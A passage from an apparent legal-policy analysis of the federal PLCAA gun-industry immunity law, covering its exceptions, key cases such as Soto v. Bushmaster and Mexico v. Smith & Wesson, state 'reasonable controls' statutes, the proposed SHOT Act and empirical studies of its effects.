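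The clause therefore bars suits over much more than murder, including some of those in which a design claim is most plausible. A mechanism that prevents accidental shots can keep a careless teenager from killing a friend, but it does little to stop a determined killer.

### Ending a case before the evidence comes out

Defendants usually invoke PLCAA in a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case based on the complaint alone. As a result, no court in *Gustafson* decided whether the pistol was defective.

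An early dismissal spares a company the cost of a trial, the risk of a large verdict, and discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a trafficking case, discovery might produce a manufacturer's sales records for each distributor, or internal messages about shops linked to crime guns. In a design case, it might produce test results and engineers' reasons for rejecting a safety feature. The plaintiff, the public and regulators may never see that material if the case ends before discovery. Another federal law shields the government's gun-tracing database from legal process.

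This makes it harder for honest plaintiffs with good cases to use the predicate exception. They must allege facts suggesting that the company *knowingly* broke the law, and the best evidence of what it knew is usually in its own files. The opposing concern, which supporters of the statute raised in 2005, is legal costs.

PLCAA does not always end a suit quickly. The state courts took about seven years to reach a final dismissal of the Gustafsons' suit, which never went to trial. Sometimes a judge needs evidence to decide whether the statute applies. This happened in a Maryland case against Walmart, after an employee bought a gun from the store where he worked and killed himself with it in a nearby parking lot. Suicide is not a crime in Maryland, so Walmart argued that he had broken the law by firing the gun on someone else's land without permission. The judge at first refused to assume this,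 then accepted it after seeing more evidence, but found that two of the statute's exceptions applied. In January 2026 a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart.

### What Congress asked for in return

Companies take on few obligations in exchange for this protection. The immunity provisions set no standard for how safe a gun must be or how carefully a manufacturer must choose its distributors. They also create no fund for victims who lose the right to sue, unlike the 1986 law that limited suits against makers of childhood vaccines. The 2005 act separately requires licensed sellers to supply a lock or other safety device with most handguns.

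In its findings, Congress cited existing federal, state and local regulation, including the Gun Control Act of 1968. The implied argument is that legislatures and agencies, not juries, should decide what gun companies must do. This approach depends on how good the regulation is, because where no statute requires a precaution, PLCAA generally removes the tort suit that might have encouraged it.

### Constitutional challenges

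Plaintiffs have challenged the statute on many constitutional grounds without lasting success. The early challenges came from plaintiffs who had already sued, because PLCAA ordered courts to dismiss pending cases immediately. New York City argued that Congress was improperly telling judges how to decide particular lawsuits. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected this argument because it found that Congress had changed the law for a whole class of cases and left judges to apply it. The court also held that Congress could pass the statute under its power to regulate interstate commerce.

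Courts also rejected other plaintiffs' arguments that PLCAA denied them due process or equal protection, took their property without compensation, or violated their First Amendment right to petition the government, which includes going to court.

The states' rights argument against PLCAA has come closest to winning. PLCAA overrides state tort law even for a local shooting. In 2020 a three-judge panel in *Gustafson* held that the statute exceeded Congress's commerce power and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The full appeals court withdrew that decision and reheard the case with nine judges. Seven thought PLCAA barred the suit and five thought the statute was constitutional, yet five voted to let the suit continue, which was possible because their reasons differed. The Pennsylvania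 Supreme Court upheld the statute in 2025. The federal government had joined the case to defend the statute, and the *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate et al., 2025) urged the U.S. Supreme Court not to hear the parents' appeal.

### Would the statute protect a publisher of gun files?

Suppose someone downloads a design from a website, prints a pistol and shoots a neighbor, who then sues the publisher. PLCAA would probably not protect the publisher, for two reasons.

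First, publishing a design is a different business from making or dealing in guns, and an unlicensed publisher cannot be a protected manufacturer or dealer of firearms. A license for some other line of work might not protect the publisher either, because if courts followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about China North, they would look at the business that gave rise to the claim.

Second, a computer file is not a weapon, a frame or a receiver. The publisher could call it a component part, but a printed gun fires without the file. The finished pistol is a firearm, but the definition also requires that it have crossed a state line, and a pistol the shooter made at home may never have done so. Calling the file part of a gun to gain immunity would also weaken the publisher's claim, in cases like Defense Distributed's, that the file is speech.

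No court appears to have ruled on the question. If this reading is right, federal law protects the manufacturer of a finished gun more than it protects someone who publishes instructions for making one. To hold the publisher liable, the neighbor would still have to prove duty, breach and proximate cause under state law, and the publisher could raise the First Amendment as a defense.

### The proposed SHOT Act

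In June 2026 Republicans in both houses of Congress introduced a bill to strengthen PLCAA. The gun industry's trade association, the NSSF, backs the bill. In The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits* (2026), the association complains that eleven states have allowed nuisance suits based on vague standards of "reasonable" conduct.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026) would settle the dispute over magazines by extending protection to accessories, including magazines and optical sights. Manufacturers would no longer need a license to qualify. The bill would also expressly override state laws that make gun companies pay for criminal misuse.

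Several exceptions would shrink:

- A knowing violation would count only if the company broke one of a few federal gun or export laws, or an equivalent state law that imposes specific obligations on gun companies alone.
- Negligent entrustment would exclude harm by anyone who did not get the gun directly from the seller. This would rule out the typical straw purchase.
- Proximate cause would mean that the defendant's unlawful conduct "directly injured" the plaintiff. A company could answer almost any shooting victim that the gunman did that.
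- Foreign governments could not use the exceptions at all. Mexico had relied on one to sue American gun companies.

The procedural changes might matter as much. Defendants could move a case from state to federal court and appeal immediately if the judge refused to dismiss it. Before discovery, plaintiffs would have to allege detailed facts about what the company knew and what caused the harm. A company that won on immunity could recover its legal fees from the plaintiff, but the bill gives a successful plaintiff no such right. As in 2005, courts would have to dismiss pending suits that the new definitions cover.

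At least one gun-rights group opposes the bill. Firearms Policy Coalition's *Sen. Cornyn's SHOT Act Badly Misses the Mark* (2026) calls for stronger protection. Knighton's *FPC Says SHOT Act Not Nearly Enough to Defend PLCAA* (2026) reports that the group was still urging senators to reject the bill in August.

Even the SHOT Act would probably not extend immunity to publishers of gun files. It would remove one obstacle by dropping the license requirement, but its new definition of a product covers accessories that people use with a gun, which probably excludes files used to make one. A publisher that gives its files away would also struggle to show that it is in the business of making, selling or importing a covered product.

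## How violations of sales and marketing laws reopen the courts

Under PLCAA's predicate exception, a company can be sued if it "knowingly violated" a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns or ammunition, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. The exception is named for that violation, the "predicate" on which the rest of the suit depends. Courts have had to interpret each part of this wording.

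*Williams v. Beemiller*, a New York case that the Congressional Research Service describes, is a straightforward example. After a student survived a shooting in 2003, he and his father alleged that a licensed dealer in Ohio had sold 87 handguns, including the one used in the shooting, to a trafficker in a single transaction. The federal Gun Control Act makes it illegal for a licensed company to knowingly falsify its sales records. The plaintiffs accused the manufacturer, distributor and dealer of breaking this and other laws by allowing straw purchases. In 2012 a state appeals court allowed the suit to proceed against all three.

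The word "knowingly" excludes careless mistakes, such as miscopying a buyer's address. It covers a clerk who records the name of a buyer he knows to be a front. In criminal law the word usually means that people knew the facts that made their conduct illegal, whether or not they knew of the statute. PLCAA does not define the word, which causes little trouble with false records but more with vaguer duties, such as a duty to act reasonably.

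The predicate exception requires only that the violation be *a* proximate cause of the harm, whereas the exception for defective guns treats a shooter's crime as the sole proximate cause. In 2024 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reasoned that a criminal's act cannot automatically break the causal chain under the predicate exception, because every suit that needs the exception involves such an act and the exception would otherwise be useless. The Supreme Court later reversed the First Circuit on a different ground. The justices found it unnecessary to address proximate cause, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

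### Which statutes are "applicable" to gun sales

In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), New York City relied on the state's criminal nuisance law, which does not mention guns. The law punishes anyone who, through unlawful or unreasonable conduct, knowingly or recklessly maintains a condition that endangers many people. The city argued that "applicable" meant capable of being applied, which would cover a nuisance law. The companies argued that the exception covered only statutes that expressly regulate their industry.

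The Second Circuit found the city's reading too broad and the companies' too narrow. It held that a statute qualifies if it expressly regulates firearms, if courts have already applied it to gun sales, or if it clearly concerns the buying and selling of guns even if it doesn't name them. The nuisance law met none of these tests, so the city lost. The city's reading would have left little of the immunity, because a plaintiff can describe almost any harmful business practice as an unreasonable danger to the public.

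The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result the next year in *Ileto v. Glock*. California has codified much of its general tort law, so the plaintiffs argued that creating a public nuisance violated a statute. The court replied that the same claim would then survive in a state that had codified its tort law but fail in one that had left it to judges. It doubted that Congress, which wanted national uniformity, had intended this. It also reasoned that Congress would not have needed PLCAA's separate exception for negligent entrustment and negligence per se if it had meant to save general tort claims. The court declined to say whether other kinds of statute might qualify.

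A 1990 District of Columbia law made manufacturers of assault weapons strictly liable for injuries. In 2008 the District's highest court held that this law could not serve as a predicate, because it did not require manufacturers or sellers to run their businesses in any particular way. Companies cannot violate a law that only makes them liable, so a legislature that wants to use the predicate exception has to impose a duty.

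Only an Indiana appeals court accepted an ordinary nuisance law. In 2007, at an earlier stage of Gary's suit, it held that the state's nuisance statute was applicable on its face and that the city did not need to show a violation of any gun law. It added that Gary had alleged such violations anyway, so the Ninth Circuit gave the ruling little weight.

### The Sandy Hook advertising case

The broadest influential reading of the exception comes from *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a Connecticut case over the 2012 murders at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Victims' families sued the companies that made and sold the killer's Bushmaster semiautomatic rifle. They sued under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law that covers all kinds of businesses. They alleged that the companies had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" rather than for hunting,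 target practice or self-defense. The killer had dreamed as a child of joining the Army, and the families said this made him especially susceptible to military-style advertising and led him to choose that rifle over the other guns available to him.

The Connecticut Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It read "applicable" to mean capable of being applied, the reading New York City had argued for without success. The court reasoned that states have traditionally dealt with the wrongful marketing of dangerous products through consumer protection laws and seldom through gun-specific ones, and that Congress presumably knew this when it put the word "marketing" in the exception. The court also relied on PLCAA's findings, which refer to harm "solely caused by others", though other courts have rejected similar arguments based on the word "solely".

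The judges also thought that the families would win under the Second Circuit's narrower test, because Connecticut courts had already applied the trade practices law to gun sales. The two courts therefore disagree about what a word means, but they might still have reached the same result in this case. The choice of test could decide a case in a state whose courts had never used their consumer protection law against a gun seller.

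In 2022 the families settled for $73 million with Remington, the main defendant, which had declared bankruptcy in 2018 and 2020. Because the case ended before trial, no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the killer, the point on which the plaintiffs in *Merrill v. Navegar* had lost.

### Mexico's claim that manufacturers helped traffickers

In August 2021 the government of Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in federal court in Massachusetts. Its complaint alleged that 70 to 90 percent of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes had come from the United States, and that traffickers brought in half a million guns a year. A U.S. government audit that year reported a Mexican estimate of 200,000. Mexico wanted the companies to pay for the resulting violence.

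Mexico accused the manufacturers of aiding and abetting American dealers who sold guns to traffickers, not of selling to traffickers themselves. The predicate exception covers aiding and abetting a federal gun crime. Mexico's main allegations were that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, refused to impose controls on their distributors and dealers, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to drug cartels.

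A trial judge dismissed most of the case under PLCAA in 2022, ruling that the exception did not cover common-law claims. The First Circuit reinstated the suit in 2024. It read the exception to cover any action in which a company has violated a suitable statute, even if the claim for damages comes from common law. It also accepted Mexico's allegation that the companies knew which dealers were making illegal sales.

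The Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 5, 2025, without dissent. Justice Kagan's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints at length, begins with the requirements for aiding and abetting. A helper must take part in a wrong with the intent to bring it about. Failing to prevent a wrong is rarely enough unless the helper had an independent duty to act. A merchant who sells ordinary goods on the open market does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some buyers will misuse them.

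Kagan illustrated the standard with two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

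In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), by contrast, victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters were recruiting and raising money on their platforms but failed to remove them. The Court ordered the suit dismissed because the companies had not encouraged ISIS supporters or treated them differently from their billion-plus other users, and had at most "stood back and watched".

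Kagan thought the gun manufacturers were much more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. By Mexico's own account, they treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. They sold to independent distributors rather than directly to dealers, and Mexico gave little reason to think that they kept track of the dealers those distributors supplied. Mexico had not named the dishonest dealers or identified any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had assisted. A plaintiff can make a more general accusation, but must then allege help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

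The allegations about design and marketing added little to Mexico's case. The AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the country, so its appeal to cartels did not make its manufacturers accomplices, and guns with Spanish names may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Mexico also complained that manufacturers had not made serial numbers harder to remove. Federal law does not require them to, and Kagan did not think this failure made them participants in the traffickers' crimes.

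### What the Court said about knowing and not acting

Kagan accepted that Mexico had adequately alleged that manufacturers knew some dealers routinely sold their guns to traffickers, and that they could have done more to identify those dealers and stop supplying them but did not. The Court held that this was indifference to the crimes, which did not amount to aiding and abetting them.

Because PLCAA bars most negligence claims, the justices had no reason to decide whether the companies had acted reasonably. In a case outside PLCAA, a plaintiff could accept everything Kagan said and still argue that the defendant negligently ignored a foreseeable danger.

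The result might also differ if a manufacturer knew more or did more. If police told a company that a particular shop was supplying traffickers, and the company then offered that shop bulk discounts, the case would resemble *Direct Sales*. The outcome is less clear if the company only kept filling the shop's orders on its usual terms. Kagan doubted that this could ever be aiding and abetting "without more", but she did not decide the point because Mexico had not plausibly alleged such knowledge.

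Justice Thomas, one of two justices who wrote separately, suggested that a plaintiff may need an earlier court finding that the company was guilty or liable, not just a plausible allegation that it broke the law. Otherwise, he wrote, companies would have to defend themselves against criminal accusations in civil suits without the protections of a criminal trial. He left the question for a later case. If courts adopted his reading, plaintiffs like the Sandy Hook families would need a ruling that the advertising was illegal before they could use the exception.

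Justice Jackson argued that Mexico was attacking industry practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit", and that Congress had passed PLCAA to stop courts from imposing such restrictions themselves. She would have rejected the suit under PLCAA even if the same practices might count as aiding and abetting in another legal setting. Her reasoning also implies that a legislature could prohibit those practices and so give future plaintiffs the violation that Mexico lacked.

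### The same question in copyright

The Supreme Court again considered secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet service to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to pirate copyrighted works. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

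In March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable on the theory before them. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service for that use. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement, with no other substantial use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it.

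The result is consistent with *Twitter* and the Mexico case, but Thomas based it on copyright precedents rather than the general law of aiding and abetting. His rule also makes liability harder to establish. As Justice Sotomayor objected, it would protect a provider that sold a connection to a customer who said a rival had cut him off for years of piracy. The test for a tailored service resembles the Maryland court's 1985 reasoning about Saturday Night Specials, since both make a seller liable for a product with hardly any lawful use.

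Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, would have decided the case with the standard from *Twitter* and the Mexico suit. Under that standard, knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person may be liable for aiding the shooting, even without wanting it to happen. Cox would not be liable because the notices it received identified an internet connection, not the person using it. The pirate could be anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. A developer that publishes model weights likewise seldom knows who is running them.

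She also warned that the ruling would make conditional immunity less effective. In 1998 Congress protected internet providers from some copyright claims if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Under the majority's rule, she argued, providers face almost no liability even without that protection, so they have little reason to adopt such a policy. Thomas replied that the 1998 law only created new defenses and never made providers liable for serving known infringers.

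### State laws written to fit the exception

By the time of the Mexico decision, several states had passed statutes that place duties directly on gun companies. Under these statutes, a company can commit the predicate violation by itself, so plaintiffs do not have to prove that it helped a criminal.

New York passed the first such law in 2021. *Brief in Opposition* (James, Underwood and colleagues, 2026), the state's defense of the law in the Supreme Court, quotes a legislative memorandum that openly describes it as a "predicate statute". The law forbids gun companies to knowingly or recklessly create or contribute to a public danger through conduct that is illegal or "unreasonable under all the circumstances". It also requires them to use reasonable controls to keep their products from being sold, possessed or used illegally in New York. The statute's examples include security against theft,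 screening to prevent sales to straw purchasers and traffickers, and measures against false advertising.

A violation that harms the public counts as a public nuisance, even if the company meant no harm. The state attorney general, a city's lawyers, or anyone the violation has harmed can sue.

Much of the new statute resembles the nuisance law on which New York City relied in 2008, but it explicitly covers the gun industry, which helps it meet the Second Circuit's test. It also requires companies to act, unlike the District of Columbia's strict liability law. If a manufacturer has a legal duty to control how its guns are sold, a plaintiff can sue over the failure to do so without showing that the manufacturer wanted traffickers to succeed.

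After *Soto*, New Jersey and California also passed laws imposing obligations on gun companies. New Jersey's 2022 law requires them to "establish, implement, and enforce reasonable controls" over how they make, distribute, sell and market their products.

### Challenges in New York and New Jersey

The NSSF and fourteen of its members sued to block New York's law about five months after it took effect, before the state had enforced it against any of them. They argued that PLCAA preempted the law. A trial judge dismissed their case in 2022, and the Second Circuit unanimously affirmed in July 2025, a month after the Mexico decision.

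The industry sued before anyone had enforced New York's law, and that affected the ruling. A challenge at that stage usually has to be facial, meaning the challenger must show that the law is invalid in every possible application. According to James and colleagues, the Second Circuit found that at least some suits under the law would fit the predicate exception, because the law expressly regulates firearms. The court also rejected the industry's argument that the exception covers only violations like the examples listed in PLCAA, such as falsifying records.

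New York's law allows liability for reckless conduct, while PLCAA requires a knowing violation. New York's law also does not repeat PLCAA's requirement of proximate cause. The court held that these differences did not invalidate the law as a whole because nothing in it contradicts the federal requirements, and a plaintiff can still prove a knowing violation that proximately caused a shooting. Judge Jacobs wrote separately that the law could be consistent with PLCAA "depending on the pleading", and that this was enough to defeat a facial challenge under the circuit's precedents.

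The Second Circuit therefore upheld the law without approving every possible suit under it. A manufacturer accused of merely reckless distribution could still argue that PLCAA protects it. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal (Stemple, 2026, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against Gun Industry*), which left the Second Circuit's decision in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

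The litigation over New Jersey's law has so far concerned when the industry may sue. The NSSF challenged the law in November 2022 and won a temporary order against it. In August 2023 the Third Circuit dismissed the case as premature and dissolved the order, because the state had not yet tried to enforce the law (Insurance Journal, 2023).

New Jersey later sued several companies under it, including Glock, and the NSSF returned to court in February 2025. This time the trial judge ruled that the association was too late, because federal courts generally avoid interfering with a state's pending enforcement case, a doctrine called *Younger* abstention. A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the NSSF's challenge to that state's law on the same ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Abstains From Gun Groups' Suit Over Maryland Nuisance Law* (2025).

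The Third Circuit disagreed in September 2026. The Shooting Wire's *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the state's position "would create a Catch-22", since the NSSF could not sue before or after enforcement. They held that the association has standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute, and that a case against one member does not prevent the association from bringing its own. They did not decide whether PLCAA preempts New Jersey's law, so that question goes back to the trial court. There the association can point to actual enforcement cases, which it could not do in New York.

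### Do these laws carry out PLCAA or defeat it?

Levin and Lytton defend the states' approach, arguing that PLCAA displaces claims judges developed through common law but leaves state legislatures free to decide how to regulate gun companies. The text gives them considerable support. The exception expressly mentions state statutes and is not limited to those that existed in 2005. In its findings, Congress complained that plaintiffs were using courts to get around legislatures, and that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature had contemplated. That complaint applies much less when a state legislature creates the liability itself.

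The industry thinks this reading makes PLCAA easy to evade. NSSF (2026) objected in its Supreme Court reply to New York that a state need only codify a general tort duty for the one industry that PLCAA protects. New York City lost in 2008 because its nuisance law was too general, and it would be odd if the state could revive much the same claim by mentioning guns in the law. The laws also threaten the national uniformity that the Ninth Circuit emphasized in *Ileto*, since a manufacturer that sells nationwide must satisfy each state's idea of reasonable controls.

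The law professor Jonathan Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, also argues from the Mexico case that the predicate exception applies only if a manufacturer took part in a violation that it wanted to succeed. This overstates the holding, because Kagan's sentence concerns accomplice liability, Mexico's only theory. A company that breaks a duty of its own is not an accomplice, and the Court did not say that such a company must have wanted a trafficker to succeed. The industry can make more use of Kagan's broader warning, in which she doubted that Congress had meant to write an exception that would "swallow most of the rule".

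How far these laws cut into gun makers' immunity depends largely on how specific their duties are. If a law bans selling one customer twenty pistols in a day, a dealer knows what is prohibited and knows when he has done it. If it requires "reasonable controls", courts must work out much of the rule after a shooting, possibly with the kind of jury that Congress distrusted. A company may also sincerely believe that its controls are reasonable, and it is unclear whether it would then be violating the law "knowingly". At the Third Circuit's hearing in June 2026, judges pressed New Jersey on what its ban on "unreasonable" conduct prohibits, as Woolston (2026) reported in *3rd Circ. Asks NJ To Define 'Unreasonable' Gunmaker Conduct*. The states' best answer is to rely on the concrete examples in their statutes. A manufacturer that keeps supplying a shop after police have shown it evidence of repeated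 straw sales would find it hard to claim that it did not know its controls were failing.

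## Whether lawsuits and immunity changed how guns are made and sold

In March 2000, five years before PLCAA, the threat of litigation persuaded Smith & Wesson to promise changes that no court had ordered. The company was the country's largest handgun maker and faced more than thirty suits. The Clinton administration had also threatened in December 1999 to back a class action by the nation's roughly 3,200 public housing authorities. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account by critics of the gun industry, describes how the company's chief executive, Ed Shultz, met secretly with officials from the Treasury and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), often at airports, until they reached a deal.

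### What Smith & Wesson promised

The governments that joined the deal agreed to drop their suits. In return, Smith & Wesson made the commitments listed in HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*. Every handgun would have a lock and a second, hidden serial number, and within a year the company would design its handguns so that a child under six could not readily operate them. The company would spend 2 percent of its annual firearms revenue to develop guns that only an authorized user could fire. It also promised not to sell guns that people could readily convert to fully automatic fire.

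Smith & Wesson's promises about sales were at least as ambitious. The company would supply only dealers who accepted a code of conduct. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home that day and would have to wait 14 days for the rest. Dealers could sell at a gun show only if every sale there followed a background check. If a disproportionate number of crime guns traced back to a dealer within three years of sale, the company would have to act and might have to cut the dealer off. The city of Gary was asking the Indiana courts for much the same thing. A five-member commission, with only one member chosen by manufacturers, would oversee compliance, and the agreement was to be enforceable as a court order.

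Many gun owners considered the deal a betrayal. The National Rifle Association's chief lobbyist called it "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and customers boycotted the company. Within a month Smith & Wesson published a "clarification". The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, seized on it in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). On the company's reading, the agreement mostly restated what it already did, and dealers had to follow the code only when selling Smith & Wesson products. Federal officials rejected this reading and said they would go to court if necessary, as Weisman (2000) reported in *Is gun maker's deal with U.S. off target?*

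Nobody ever enforced the agreement. Shultz had lost his job by September 2000. In May 2001 the company's British owner sold it for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a start-up that developed childproof safety devices for guns. The owner had paid more than $100 million for the company in 1987. The new Bush administration then abandoned the deal.

*Smoking Gun* blames the boycott for the company's collapse and says sales fell by nearly 40 percent in a year. But gun sales were falling across the industry. In the week the company was sold, ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported a steep national decline and cited a large Georgia shop whose sales had dropped by about 20 percent. The boycott probably did serious damage, but it is hard to say how much of the company's decline it caused.

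No other manufacturer signed. Glock's general counsel had joined the talks in February 2000 and left in early March. Andrew Cuomo, who led the negotiations as HUD secretary, later wrote that the other companies chose to wait, expecting George W. Bush to win the presidency and give them immunity. Cuomo had an interest in explaining why no one else joined his deal, but the companies had good reason to wait. Thirteen states had already passed laws blocking city suits, and Smith & Wesson's experience showed the risk of settling when competitors did not.

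### How gun shops responded to stings and suits

The evidence about gun shops is better. Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006) studied the stings and lawsuits in Chicago, Detroit and Gary in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply*. They counted guns that police recovered within a year of retail sale, because a short interval suggests that the buyer was supplying criminals. They then checked whether the trend changed when the stings became public, and compared these cities with others that had no stings.

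In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 31 to 59 percent). Detroit had a gradual decline, and Gary had no significant change. The comparison cities had no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit.

These results do not match the outcomes in court, where Chicago lost its suit and Gary won the right to proceed. The effect on Chicago's shops therefore cannot have depended on the city winning. Because the stings and suits happened at the same time, the study cannot separate dealers' fear of paying damages from their fear of selling to an undercover officer.

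New York City later ran stings on out-of-state dealers and sued those who went along with obvious straw purchases. PLCAA did not protect these dealers, because the city accused them of making illegal sales. Twenty-four of them settled and agreed to follow certain sales practices under a court-appointed monitor. In *Expert Report*, the public health researcher Daniel Webster (2025) used sales records from ten of the dealers and found that the probability of New York police later recovering a gun these dealers had sold fell by 82 percent after the settlements. Webster wrote the report as a paid expert for Philadelphia in its suit against two gun shops, and the ten dealers may not be typical of all 24. Still, the drop is very large, and the settlements required specific changes that could plausibly have produced it.

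Webster's Milwaukee research suggests that publicity can have a similar effect without a lawsuit. In 1999, news reports identified one shop as the country's leading source of traced crime guns. Within days, its owners announced they would stop selling the cheap handguns that criminals favored. Police then recovered 66 percent fewer of the shop's guns within a year of sale from someone other than the buyer. The number fell by 48 percent even among the better guns the shop still sold, so the owners had probably changed more than their stock. After Congress restricted the release of tracing data in 2003, the number for all the shop's guns rose by 203 percent. The combined figures for other dealers showed no comparable changes.

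These studies suggest that outside pressure can change how shops behave. They provide much less evidence about manufacturers, which are further from the buyer and which PLCAA protects more fully.

### Attempts to measure the effect of PLCAA

There is little research on the statute itself. In *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2024), the economist Mark Gius found no earlier study of whether the law had increased gun sales. He used annual data from all fifty states for 1999 to 2016, a total of 900 observations. Nobody publishes state sales figures, so he used federal background checks per 1,000 people as a substitute. He controlled for income, education, unemployment, hunting licenses and several other factors.

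Gius estimates that PLCAA added about 41 background checks per 1,000 people a year, compared with an average of 76 over the whole period. He attributes the increase to handguns and finds no significant effect on rifles and shotguns. He suggests that more handguns may have led to more homicides and suicides, but he does not test this.

The design cannot support so large a conclusion. Gius's model has the form

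y(i,t) = a + s(i) + u(t) + b·X(i,t) + e(i,t),

where y is the rate of background checks in state i and year t, s is a fixed effect for each state, u is an effect for each year, and X contains the other variables, including one for PLCAA. That variable is 0 in every state before the law and 1 in every state afterward. Because it never differs between states in the same year, the year effects already contain everything it could explain. A statistical program can produce a separate estimate for PLCAA only by leaving out some of the year effects, and the answer then depends on which ones it leaves out.

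In practice, the model's estimate of PLCAA's effect includes some of the effect of the many other things that changed nationally after 2005. Gius himself cites research finding that Barack Obama's election in 2008 raised gun sales by 25 percent, as buyers feared new restrictions. The handgun figure also appears to include background checks run for reasons other than handgun purchases, such as carry permits, because the study's averages for handguns and long guns add up to its average for all checks.

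Advocates sometimes rely on simpler comparisons. *How 20 Years of Gun Industry Immunity Has Made Gun Crime Worse*, from the gun-control group Giffords, reports that American companies made 3.2 million guns in 2005 and 13.8 million in 2021. Smith & Wesson's revenue rose from $125.8 million in 2005 to $535.8 million in 2024. The industry prospered under immunity, but these figures cannot establish that immunity was the cause. Demand was also exceptional in 2021, with more than 38 million background checks.

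A better study would be hard to design because PLCAA took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Courts and state legislatures had also already given gun makers much of the protection it provided. According to an industry account in The Shooting Wire (2026), many of the city suits ended under state laws passed between 1999 and 2001. No judgment against a manufacturer over criminal misuse had survived appeal, so the damages companies could expect to pay before 2005 may have been small. If so, immunity might have changed little beyond their legal bills.

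Comparing states with and without their own immunity laws would not show whether immunity changed how guns are made, because a company usually sells the same pistol nationwide. Prices, insurance and share values are also hard to use as evidence. Gun companies' insurance contracts are not public, and most of the companies are privately held, so an analysis of share prices would rest mainly on Smith & Wesson and Sturm, Ruger. Investors had also watched Congress debate immunity for years, so share prices may have adjusted gradually, well before the final vote.

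Everytown Law argues that PLCAA deterred people from suing for nearly two decades. This may be the law's most important effect and the hardest to observe, because there is no record of the safety features that unfiled suits might have produced.

The newer state laws that impose duties on gun companies may offer a better test. According to Giffords, eleven states passed such laws at different times between 2021 and 2026. Researchers could measure how quickly guns from local shops turn up in crimes before and after each law, then compare the change with the trend in states that had not yet passed one.

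### The suits over converted Glocks

Glock makes the most popular pistols in the United States. A cheap illegal part called a switch can turn a Glock into a machine gun. Federal law treats the switch itself as a machine gun, and Glock does not make or sell it. Chicago police recovered more than 1,300 converted Glocks between 2021 and May 2024, according to Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety, Chicago Lawsuit Seeking to Hold Glock* (2025).

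Chicago first sued Glock over converted pistols in early 2024. That July it filed a new case in state court that also named Glock's Austrian parent and two local gun shops. City of Chicago's *Complaint Chicago v Glock et al* (2024) calls Glocks the guns that criminals favor most and cites more than 8,000 recovered in criminal investigations from 2017 to 2021. That number partly reflects how many Glocks people own. The converted pistols are stronger evidence, because other brands are harder to convert.

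Chicago argues that a manufacturer should make its product harder to modify illegally if it knows that the modification is easy and that many people are doing it. This argument avoids one weakness of the city's earlier suit, which tried to hold companies responsible for shops and buyers they did not control, because Glock controls its own design. Lawful owners don't need a pistol that converts easily, so a redesign would do them little harm unless it made the gun less reliable or more expensive. Critics of open-weight AI can make a similar argument about safeguards that users are known to remove.

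Glock argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the wrongdoers are the people who convert its pistols, since anyone who fits a switch commits a crime even before using the gun in another. It compares the suit to Chicago's attempt to blame carmakers for car thefts. It also defends the pistol's design, which has stayed basically the same since the 1980s, as simple and exceptionally reliable, and notes that Chicago did not want to stop police from using it.

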